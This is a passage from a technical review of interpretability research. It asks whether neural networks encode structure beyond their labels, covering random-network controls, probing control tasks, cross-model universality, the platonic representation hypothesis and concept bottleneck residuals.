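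Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler case, where the inputs form four clouds of points whose centres lie at right angles. Two clouds are labelled +1 and two −1. A network with one hidden layer starts with small random weights, so each neuron responds slightly positively to some clouds and slightly negatively to others. For the +1 clouds, training raises each response at a rate proportional to its square. A positive response therefore grows faster and faster, while a negative one shrinks towards zero and stalls. About a quarter of the neurons start out positive for the first +1 cloud and negative for the second, and end up responding strongly only to the first. As a result, the two clouds get different representations despite sharing a label.

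The proof assumes fixed output weights and an input dimension much larger than the cube of the number of samples. It also covers only a limited number of training steps, so it explains how unlabelled distinctions can arise but not why they persist through a long training run.

### Where fine structure disappears

Networks can evidently learn distinctions that their training labels leave out, but training can also destroy those distinctions. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100 with a supervised contrastive objective, which trains the network to give nearby vectors to images with the same label. At successive stages, they trained linear probes to recognise the 100 original classes. The probes' accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the data, reaching around 80% for some classes,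 and then fell, although accuracy on the 20 groups never did.

By the end of training, the probes' accuracy on the original classes was 26%. Identifying the group correctly every time and guessing among its five classes would give 20%, so little of the finer structure was left. Xue and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, some solutions that minimise the objective keep the subclasses, but the one with the smallest weights does not. They suspect that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends towards such simple solutions. Adding an objective that doesn't use the labels raised the final accuracy on the 100 classes to 41%. Unlabelled structure may therefore be easier to find in a copy of the network saved halfway through training than in the finished one.

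Theoretical work is consistent with this. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) analyses a model in which a network trained on fine labels learns a subclass's features about as fast as those of the whole class, because both are about equally common among images with the same label. Under coarse labels, the subclass's features are rarer than those shared by the whole class. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives training settings that keep the variance within each class above zero.

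Categories broader than the labels can fade from the representation too. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) examined how an ImageNet classifier arranges the average vectors of its classes. The arrangement still reflected broader categories at the end of training, but less clearly than before. The paper predicts, but did not observe, full collapse in larger networks trained for longer.

A much larger experiment had the opposite result. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a network to match 214 million images of organisms with their taxonomic and common names, covering about 952,000 taxa. These labels do not give an animal's sex or life stage, but classifiers trained on the network's vectors could still tell juveniles from adults and males from females. The classifiers did better as the network's training set grew from one million images to 214 million.

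The differences within a species also became more nearly perpendicular to the differences between species. Gu and colleagues explain this by showing that, once species are well separated, the objective penalises variation within a species only along the directions that separate species. Variation perpendicular to those directions is not penalised, and it would largely survive if an analyst used projection to remove the differences between species.

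Captions could explain part of this result, because the network started from a version of CLIP and continued to train on 26 million captioned web images. Some of those captions may well have mentioned chicks or males. The improvement with more species-labelled images suggests that captions don't explain all of it. It is unclear why Gu and colleagues' objective preserved fine structure when Xue and colleagues' destroyed it, since the experiments differ in scale, number of classes, use of text and starting weights. A positive control on one kind of network is therefore weak evidence about another kind.

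### Planted features

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders on synthetic data built from known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data vector by adding up about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and counted an original direction as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

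When all features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were far more common than others, as in real language models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. A design can therefore reconstruct its input well and still miss more than 90% of the features. Rare features are the most likely to be missed, and properties that no one has labelled may often be rare.

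### Untrained networks

An untrained network has learned nothing, so whatever a method finds in it must come from the inputs, the architecture or the method itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such networks as a control for sparse autoencoders. They took language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on the original and randomised models, had a language model describe a sample of features, and tested how well the descriptions predicted which words activated each feature.

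The scores were often similar for trained and randomised models, particularly the larger ones. They fell to about chance only in a separate control. In that control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a word a new random input vector. Text consists of distinct words, most of them rare, and random layers seem to preserve this pattern well enough for an autoencoder to find it.

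The features themselves did differ. Most features in the randomised models responded to one word or a few at every layer, whereas features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. A description such as "the word 'river'" can be accurate even if the network has learned nothing, so Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the features are as well as how well people or models can describe them.

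Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed its directions or activation patterns at random values, or kept its directions close to random starting points. On interpretability, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. The restricted versions still learned something, and the loosest restriction let a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. But the differences in score were small, so high scores on these tests cannot show that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

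### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A then-standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Its simplest example uses 300 sentences from film reviews and a BERT language model with random weights. Several principal components correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, and a probe can partly predict whether it is.

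Correcting for the number of tests should remove those correlations. Other cases are harder. The paper collects published examples of probes that recover information from random vectors, and of maps of the pixels behind a prediction that look plausible even after the network's weights are randomized. Methods that search for the parts of a network responsible for a computation have also found such parts in random networks.

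The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on many randomised networks and compare. If *B* randomised networks produce scores of their own, the *p*-value of the real network is

*p* = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

The paper tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks each. Probes for sentiment did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only in the middle layers. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The input word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance.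 Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layers.

These results are compatible with BERT having information about sentiment. Words like "awful" reveal a good deal about a review, and even random layers pass some of this on. The control measures what training added. A property also found in an untrained network can still be outside the label set, but the network did not have to learn it.

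Other kinds of randomisation are useful for testing other claims. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe is memorising, and re-randomising one block of layers tests what that block contributes. Rotating the vectors at random preserves all distances, so it is useless for testing a claim about clusters, but it works well for testing a claim that single neurons are special.

Someone who tests 70 dimensions at a threshold of 0.05 should expect three or four to pass by chance. One solution is to record only the highest dimension score from each randomised network and require a dimension of the real network to beat 95% of these scores.

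*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such tests a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well even when all of them beat a random one. For example, the original and rotated axes for fur and water reproduce exactly the same distances. In such cases the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than whichever one the method returns.

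### Shuffled labels and control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) helped establish the practice of comparing a probe with one trained on random labels. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same at every occurrence, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They called the difference between accuracy on the real and control tasks "selectivity".

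| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe was not meaningfully better on the real task, but it was much better at memorising. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

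*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on a control task, which assigns random tags based on word identity, reflects only the probe. The representation contains word identity, so part of the control score comes from the representation. Under the disputed assumption, the paper's own probing method would look unselective because it scored 74% on a control task, but the paper's other tests indicated otherwise.

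Later controls test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they detect something besides position.

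Shuffling also shows how much a set of labels explains by chance. As in the earlier regression with 2,343 random labels, the share is about the number of labels divided by the number of items. For example, 100 random labels explain about 10% of the variance across 1,000 items, because they span 100 of the 1,000 directions in which a column of the representation can vary. For a single column, the figure will usually fall between 7% and 13%. On new items, the same regression explains about −11% of the variance, which is worse than always predicting the mean. Regressing out 100 random labels on the same items also removes about a tenth of the variance of any unlabelled dimension.

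### Shuffled items and the largest eigenvalue

Representational similarity analysis needs a different kind of shuffling. Each item appears in many pairs, so the entries of a dissimilarity table are not independent, and shuffling them one by one would make chance agreement look rarer than it is. The analyst should instead shuffle the items in one table, moving each item's row and column together. The three items in the earlier example, two babies and an empty bassinet, can be ordered in only six ways. The network and the person agreed best in the true order, but the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/6, so even a correlation of 0.95 is no evidence.

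Principal components have a chance level as well. Suppose a residual with 500 columns and 2,000 items contains only independent noise with a variance of 1. No direction truly varies more than any other, but principal component analysis picks the direction that happens to vary most in the sample. For large tables, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory puts the variance along that direction, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, near

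(1 + √(500/2,000))² = 1.5² = 2.25

The smallest eigenvalue is near 0.25, so the leading component of pure noise has nine times the variance of the last. With 50,000 items, the largest eigenvalue would be near 1.21.

Noise can also hide a real dimension. In the same setting, a direction with a true variance below 1.5 does not stand out from the noise. A direction with a true variance of 2, twice that of the noise, produces an eigenvalue near 2.5, only slightly above the limit. The component that the analysis returns is still about 39 degrees away from the true direction, so the items at its two ends may represent the property poorly.

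Real residuals have columns with unequal variances, so the formula does not apply directly. Shuffling each column separately across items solves this, because it keeps each column's variance and destroys the correlations between columns. Repeating the shuffle 100 times and taking the largest eigenvalue each time gives 100 values to compare with the largest eigenvalue of the real residuals. If the items include near-duplicates, such as successive frames from one wildlife camera, each shuffle should move them together, or the limit will be too low.

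A component that exceeds this limit reflects a real correlation in the vectors. It may still come from an interaction between labelled attributes, wrong labels, or a peculiarity of one training run. Only a comparison with separately trained networks can rule out a peculiarity of the training run.

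## Whether different networks find the same dimensions

Two networks that start from different random weights end up with different numbers in their vectors, even if the rest of their training is identical. If both contain a dimension that orders photographs in the same way, the cause must be something they share, which rules out the starting weights. If the networks also differ in architecture and training objective, the main remaining candidate is the data. Finding the same dimension in such networks is therefore evidence that it reflects the data rather than a peculiarity of one network.

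Finding the same dimension in different networks makes it unlikely to be an accident of training, but it may still reflect a regularity in the training pictures rather than in the world. Two ImageNet classifiers learn from the same photographs and the same 1,000 class names, so a dimension they share may follow those names. Networks trained on ImageNet without labels still share its photographs, which contain the photographers' habits and the traces of JPEG compression that Ramos and colleagues detected.

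### Matching dimensions across 162 models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* tests whether the same dimensions recur across 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 12 models of other designs. The researchers ran each model on 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of the 1,854 objects in THINGS, and recorded the vectors from the layer before the output. Non-negative factorisation of each model's similarity table then gave 50 dimensions per model, or 8,100 in total. Each dimension is a list of 22,248 weights, one per photograph, so dimensions from different models can be compared directly.

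To compare two models, the researchers paired the 50 dimensions of one with the 50 of the other, using each dimension once and choosing the pairing with the highest total agreement. They measured agreement as the squared cosine between two dimensions' lists of weights. If each dimension were matched to its closest counterpart instead, 43% of dimensions would have no partner and others would have several. Scores from the two procedures correlated at 0.98, so the choice between them made little difference to the results.

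The weights are never negative, so even unrelated dimensions agree to some degree. Two unrelated dimensions that are each equally active in half of the photographs have a squared cosine of about 0.25. If each is active in only a tenth of the photographs, the figure is about 0.01. Without a correction, broad dimensions would therefore look more widely shared than narrow ones. The researchers shuffled the photographs in one model 1,000 times, repeated the pairing each time, and set a threshold *a* that chance agreement exceeded in only 5% of shuffles. They then converted each agreement *s* to

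(*s* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

and replaced negative results with zero. With a threshold of 0.25, an agreement of 0.40 shrinks to 0.20. A dimension's universality score is the average of these corrected values over the other 161 models.

The scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement. Repeated factorisations of the same model also fell short of 1, with a median of 0.84. Most models had some dimensions that were widely shared and some that hardly any other model had.

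Dimensions from trained models scored 0.196 on average. Against the same trained models, random noise scored 0.030, principal components of the raw pixels 0.031, and untrained networks 0.047. So the dimensions that trained models share mostly come from training. But untrained networks averaged 0.223 when scored against each other. Finding the same dimension in different networks is therefore not enough to show that they had to learn it.

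Architecture had no significant effect on the scores of 64 ImageNet classifiers, and neither model size nor accuracy predicted scores across the collection. The content of the training data may matter more. Among four models with the same architecture and objective, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, one trained on scenes 0.086, and one trained on ImageNet 0.106. These results are consistent with shared dimensions reflecting the data, although the datasets also differed in size. Seven versions of CLIP trained on different web collections had similar scores, which suggests that the exact collection is not critical. But large web collections contain similar kinds of pictures and probably share some files. A stricter test would score each dimension only against models trained on none of the same images.

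### What the widely shared dimensions represent

The researchers grouped the 8,100 dimensions into 1,059 clusters and asked people to label one dimension from each. For each dimension, raters saw the 64 photographs with the highest weights, at most one per object, and decided whether they shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. The majority label was "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared, while 80% of the most shared were labeled "concept" or "both". The majority labels from two random halves of the raters matched 57% of the time, but the difference between 78% and 4% is much too large for disagreement among raters to explain.

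A second measure, category consistency, does not depend on raters. It is

*η²* = variance between object categories / total variance

If a dimension gives the same weight to all 12 photographs of each object, such as a spoon, its *η²* is 1. If it responds to dark backgrounds regardless of the object, its *η²* is close to the chance level of 1,854/22,248, or 0.08. A regression on the 1,854 object names would explain a share *η²* of the dimension's variance and leave 1 − *η²* in the residual.

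Across all 8,100 dimensions, *η²* and universality correlated at 0.63. In the most shared tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variance was between categories. In the least shared tenth, about 71% was within categories, though object names still explained the other 29%, well above chance.

Shared dimensions are also closer to biological vision. The researchers split each model's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half and used each to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The more shared half was right 42% of the time and the less shared half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The more shared half also better predicted neural activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Models with higher universality predicted both kinds of data better. Adjusting for each model's average *η²* left universality's correlation with neural prediction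 essentially unchanged (0.74 before, 0.76 after) and reduced its correlation with the prediction of human choices from 0.76 to 0.58. A tendency to sort photographs by object therefore does not fully account for these correlations.

### What a filter for recurrence discards

The results above suggest that someone looking for structure beyond the labels would probably lose it by keeping only the dimensions that recur across networks and that people can interpret. Object names explain most of the variance in the dimensions that meet both criteria, and the dimensions with the most unexplained variance meet neither.

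The discarded dimensions still matter for reproducing the model's similarity table. The loss in accuracy from removing a dimension was almost unrelated to its universality (a correlation of 0.01). Many dimensions in the less shared half must also be stable, because three quarters of all dimensions scored at least 0.75 for agreement between repeated factorisations of the same model. They could still be peculiar to one training run, because the researchers did not repeat the training.

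A dimension can also have a low universality score even when other models contain the same information. One model might have a single dimension for pets where another has one for cats and one for dogs, and one-to-one pairing would score this as partial disagreement. The rating task has a similar limitation, because a dimension that separated dark wolves from pale ones would probably look meaningless in a grid that can show only one wolf.

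Common properties are also more likely to recur across networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) found that language models agreed more closely about frequent words than about rare ones, apparently because they had seen too few examples of the rare ones. A real but rare property may fail to recur for the same reason. Properties with little variance can be shared too. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) aligned brain activity across people and found shared dimensions far beyond the few that vary most. If artificial networks resemble the brain in this respect, comparing 50 dimensions per model would miss most of what they share.

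Using earlier layers avoids part of the problem. Raters labelled only 3% of dimensions from early layers as purely conceptual, and when dimensions were compared only with others from the same depth, the early ones were more widely shared than those near the output. But the more shared dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth, so selecting dimensions that recur across networks still favours those people already understand.

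The most direct test would compare models using only photographs of the same object, because the object's name can't explain differences between them. The researchers tried this, but the scores were almost the same as after shuffling the photographs. They concluded that 12 photographs per object were too few. Whether vision models share individual dimensions within object categories therefore remains open.

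### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the much broader "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that as networks grow and learn from more varied data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. The most striking evidence came from comparing image networks with language models that had never processed a photograph.

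The comparison used 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, the method compares the 10 most similar images according to the image network with the 10 most similar captions according to the language model, and counts how many match. The average share of matches is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which would be about 0.01 by chance. More capable language models had higher scores. Shared photographs cannot explain the matches, because the language model receives only captions. However, the test can detect only properties that the captions mention or imply, which seriously limits its use for studying structure beyond human descriptions.

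Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when there is nothing to find. One reason is width. If two representations with *d₁* and *d₂* numbers per item are independent, and every number has a variance of 1, the squared covariances between them still add up to

*d₁d₂* / (*n* − 1)

on average over *n* items. Wider models therefore look more similar by chance. The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Models with 24 and 32 layers offer 768 chances for a high score.

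Their correction repeatedly shuffles the captions, using the same shuffle for all layers, and records the highest score over all layer pairs each time. The threshold that 5% of these scores exceed then replaces *a* in the formula from the 162-model study.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of models. Before correction, scores from centred kernel alignment, which compares whole tables of similarities, correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. After correction, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours were. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

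#### Is the agreement local, and how fine is it?

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that the nearest-neighbour score ignores distances, whereas the global measures depend on them. This may explain some of the contrast that seemed to come from local versus global structure. To test this, they built a global measure that also ignores distances. It links all the items into one network with the smallest possible total length, separately for each model, and counts the links that two models share. After the same correction, this agreement still grew with model capability. The trend faded when the lengths of the shared links also had to match, as did the nearest-neighbour trend when distances had to match. On this evidence, models converge on which items belong together, both locally and across the whole collection, but much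 less on how far apart the items are.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raise the more serious objection that neighbours among 1,024 items are not very close. The nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. With millions of items, the image network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the image–text score for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of image networks and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The image–text score remained stable only if the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the remaining agreement is mainly about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues consider this unsurprising in models trained on overlapping internet data.

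Their results within ImageNet classes give more reason to think that different networks find the same dimensions. When six language models used detailed captions to rank pairs of photographs from the same class by similarity, their rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The class name cannot produce this agreement, because it is the same for every photograph in the class, although overlapping words in the captions might produce some of it. Image networks also agreed with each other on fine structure. Within classes, agreement between image networks and language models reached 77% to 85% of the level between image networks, compared with 51% to 58% for all pairs of photographs. This is slightly at odds with the conclusion that the two kinds of model share only coarse structure. But agreement between whole similarity tables does not show that any single dimension recurs across networks.

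Results with better captions support part of the original claim. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., November 2026) compared 21 language models with an image network. Agreement correlated with language-model capability at 0.46 on noisy Wikipedia captions and at 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. The correlation was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were cut to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. The image–text agreement score was just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. However, Herbst and colleagues again used 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, so the objection about coarse categories still applies.

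*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. Correcting for this changes which models appear to agree best with image networks and how agreement appears to change with model size.

Even perfect agreement between networks would not show that they have found the structure of reality. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that independently trained systems share much structure but reject the platonic explanation. All the available data come from human activity on Earth, so the shared structure may reflect human bodies, interests and surroundings. Comparing more networks trained on human data cannot rule this out.

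### Where brains and networks part

Brains are a useful additional comparison because they do not learn from ImageNet. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (November 2026), Mineault argued that networks do not keep becoming more like brains as they improve, though they should if the platonic hypothesis held exactly for brains. Networks account for only about half of the variance in the activity of neurons in high-level visual cortex, roughly the same as ten years ago. Linsley, Feng and Serre found that image classifiers above about 70% accuracy on their main task predict these neurons less well than weaker classifiers do.

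The mismatch also depends on the direction of prediction. Muzellec and Kar found it harder to predict a network's units from neurons than to predict neurons from the network, and concluded that networks have dimensions the brain lacks. Electrodes reach only a small sample of neurons, so a property encoded elsewhere in the brain could look absent. But the limits of recording alone would not explain why networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images were easier to predict from neurons than ordinary networks were. Mineault suggests that ordinary networks learn many fragile features that the brain does not use.

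This seems to conflict with work by Chen and Bonner, who found a small set of dimensions common to brains and many networks. Mineault argues that their method mainly detects the directions with the most variance, so networks can share a few high-variance dimensions while each also has many low-variance ones of its own. In the 162-model study, however, the unshared dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarities as the shared ones, so the dimensions specific to one network are not all low-variance.

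## Whether the network uses what the labels miss

A dimension can recur in dozens of networks without affecting what any of them does. Suppose a classifier scores each class by a weighted sum *w·x* of the entries in its last vector *x*, and the difference between beach and indoor volleyball lies along the direction *v*. Moving *x* a distance *t* along *v* changes the score by *t*(*w·v*). If *v* is at right angles to the weights of every class, no score changes, so the network makes the same decisions with or without the dimension, even though a linear probe could still separate the two kinds of volleyball perfectly.

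Probes therefore show what a network encodes, not what it uses. The edited photographs of Mahner and colleagues have the same limit, because they test what changes a dimension's score, not what depends on it. Testing use requires withholding information from the network and measuring the effect on its output. Researchers either keep only the named concepts and measure how much performance remains, or remove one property and keep everything else.

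### Concept completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked how accurate a network could be if it had only a given set of concepts. They split the network at one layer and represent each concept as a direction in that layer. An input's score on a concept is its projection onto that direction, with low values set to zero. A small second network turns the scores back into a full-sized vector, which the original network's remaining layers process as usual. The completeness score is

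*η* = (*A*_concepts − *A*_chance) / (*A*_network − *A*_chance)

where *A*_concepts is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores, *A*_network is the accuracy of the intact network, and *A*_chance is the accuracy of guessing. Keeping the original layers ties the result to this network. A new classifier might find uses for the concepts that the original one never learned.

CIFAR-100 provides a simple example. Its 100 classes are divided into 20 groups of five, which *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) uses as a deliberately incomplete set of concepts. Guessing an image's class from its group alone is correct 20% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing among all 100 classes. If the intact network is right 80% of the time, the completeness of the groups is (0.20 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.24. The other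 76% of the network's accuracy above chance depends on distinctions within groups.

Yeh and colleagues also search for directions that maximize completeness. In a classifier of film reviews with 90% accuracy, four such directions had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Two responded mostly to negative phrases and two mostly to positive ones. The researchers then appended phrases typical of each direction to the test reviews. The classifier's average score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 with phrases from the most negative direction and rose to 0.678 with phrases from the most positive one.

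A network can use the named concepts even when their completeness score is low. Suppose its output is 1 when an odd number of *m* independent yes-or-no properties are present. Someone who knows all but one of the properties can only guess the output, so those properties have a completeness score of zero, although the network uses every one of them. Adding the last property raises the score to 1.

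A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures accuracy, not agreement with the network. Two classifiers that each label 90% of reviews correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them. Yeh and colleagues point out that if a set of directions is complete but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain. Such a set would be a good place to look for unnamed structure.

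### Adding a residual pathway

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, build this restriction into the network. One part predicts named concepts such as "black wings", and a classifier decides from those predictions alone. Because the named concepts are rarely complete, many later versions add a second pathway:

*ŷ* = *Ψ_c*(*c*) + *Ψ_r*(*r*)

Here *c* contains the concept scores, *r* contains unnamed numbers that the model learns, and *Ψ_c* and *Ψ_r* are classifiers whose outputs are summed. Other versions feed *c* and *r* to a single classifier. This residual is a learned pathway rather than the remainder of a regression, but it has a similar purpose. The accuracy it adds should measure what the named concepts lack.

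*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tested such models with only 22 concepts on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. A model without a residual identified 47.6% of the birds, and one with a residual of 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%.

That gain of 26 points may arise because the 22 concepts are too few or because the model predicts them badly. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish these explanations by including a baseline linear classifier that receives the true concept labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the birds and for 50 animal classes.

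| What the classifier receives | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted concepts | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| True concepts | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| Predicted concepts and residual | 68.2 | 91.8 |
| Everything (ordinary network) | 64.8 | 92.5 |

For the birds, the residual adds 20 points, but the result is still well below what 22 correctly predicted concepts would allow. The residual may only be making up for misread concepts, so this gain is not evidence of structure beyond the labels. For the animals, the model with a residual beats the true concepts by more than 15 points, so it must be using information that the nine labels do not contain. Much of that information probably corresponds to named attributes, since the researchers had removed 76 of the dataset's 85.

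In language models, too, named concepts leave out something useful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts the next word from a vector that is the sum of three parts: known concepts, concepts learned without names, and a remainder. Training the model without the remainder lowered its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a text continues, from about 0.36 to 0.31 (guessing gives 0.25). Concepts then accounted for 100% of the vector, but only because the design excluded everything else.

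### Turning the residual into words

In *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) try to name what the residual contains. They use CLIP, which places images and texts in the same space, so projecting a photograph's vector onto the vector for "striped" gives a score for that concept. The residual consists of a few extra, unnamed vectors. Each training step first adjusts the classifier for the named concepts, then holds it fixed and fits the residual to the remaining errors. As in regression, any information the named concepts share with the residual is therefore attributed first to the named concepts.

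The method then replaces the unnamed vectors one at a time. Each replacement has to improve the classification, while a penalty pulls it towards the five closest words in a large bank of nouns and adjectives. The words found this way included "nectar", which helped to distinguish honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough", which helped to distinguish hawthorn fruit from peaches.

On CIFAR-10, a model with 237 original concepts and 10 discovered ones reached 88.0% accuracy, close to the 88.6% of a classifier that uses the whole CLIP vector. On CIFAR-100, a model with 372 original concepts and 15 discovered ones reached 67.9%, compared with 70.0% for the whole vector. On six collections of photographs with attribute labels, the discovered concepts raised average accuracy from 58.1% to 70.1%, compared with 77.1% for the whole vector. The gain was smallest for birds, from 59.9% to 62.4%, compared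 with 72.1% for the whole vector. Shang and colleagues suspect that common words cannot capture the fine differences between birds.

The residual left after this procedure is a better candidate for unnamed structure than the original residual, but the procedure cannot describe it, because the penalty pushes every replacement towards existing words. If the useful direction lies between several words, the procedure will produce a compromise whose nearest word is only partly right.

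Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, look for missing concepts in the classifier's weights. They train an image network whose vectors line up with CLIP's, then approximate the weight vector *v* of each class by a weighted sum of concept vectors *t_i*:

*R* = *v* − Σ *α_i t_i*

The class score is the product of *v* and the image's vector, so *R* directly affects the decision, whereas the regression residual of a representation might not. To interpret *R*, the method repeatedly finds the phrase whose vector is closest to *R* in direction and subtracts that phrase's contribution. For the yellow-breasted chat, a songbird, the first phrases included "tree" and "melodious song". A photograph can't show a song, so the closest phrase need not describe what the network detects.

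Recovering a network's accuracy from named concepts is also weak evidence that the names are right. If a vector has two entries, its projections onto any two non-parallel directions determine it, whatever we call those directions. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) makes the same point for *d* entries: if a linear classifier can separate the classes, they will, with high probability, stay separable when projected onto a number of random concept vectors proportional to *d*.

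This may explain a result from Tan and colleagues, whose network identified 83.3% of the birds in CUB. When they approximated its weights using a random 5% of 10,000 phrases, accuracy was 44.1%. It rose to 80.3% with 10% of the phrases and 82.9% with 20%. They conclude that many phrases are redundant. But the CLIP version they used has vectors with 1,024 entries, so 1,000 sufficiently varied phrases, the number in the 10% sample, would nearly span the whole space even if they had nothing to do with birds. Repeating the test with the same number of random vectors would show how much the phrases' meanings contribute.

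### Leakage

Residual pathways can also duplicate the named concepts, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model sorts items into squares and circles, and shape is its only named concept. The concept is complete, so the residual has nothing to add. But if both pathways train together, the model may learn the score *b* + 3*r*, where *b* is the predicted shape (+1 for a square, −1 for a circle) and *r* is a copy of it. Replacing *r* with its value from another item chosen at random then cuts accuracy to 50%, which makes the residual look essential even though it contains nothing beyond the label.

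Leakage also interferes with human correction, one of the main attractions of these models. If the model misclassifies a square as a circle, the score is −1 − 3 = −4. Correcting *b* to +1 raises the score only to −2, so the model still predicts "circle".

The concept scores can leak as well. A score of 0.73 for "black wings" can carry information that a yes or no could not. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define separate measures for surplus information about the task and about other concepts. This leakage biases the measurement in the opposite direction, because when the scores of named concepts carry unnamed structure, those concepts look more complete than they are and the residual seems to add little.

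Zabounidis and colleagues test for leakage by replacing parts of the classifier's input with the true concepts, another image's concepts, or a random residual. If the set of concepts is complete and there is no leakage, using another image's concepts should reduce accuracy to about chance, while using a random residual should not reduce accuracy.

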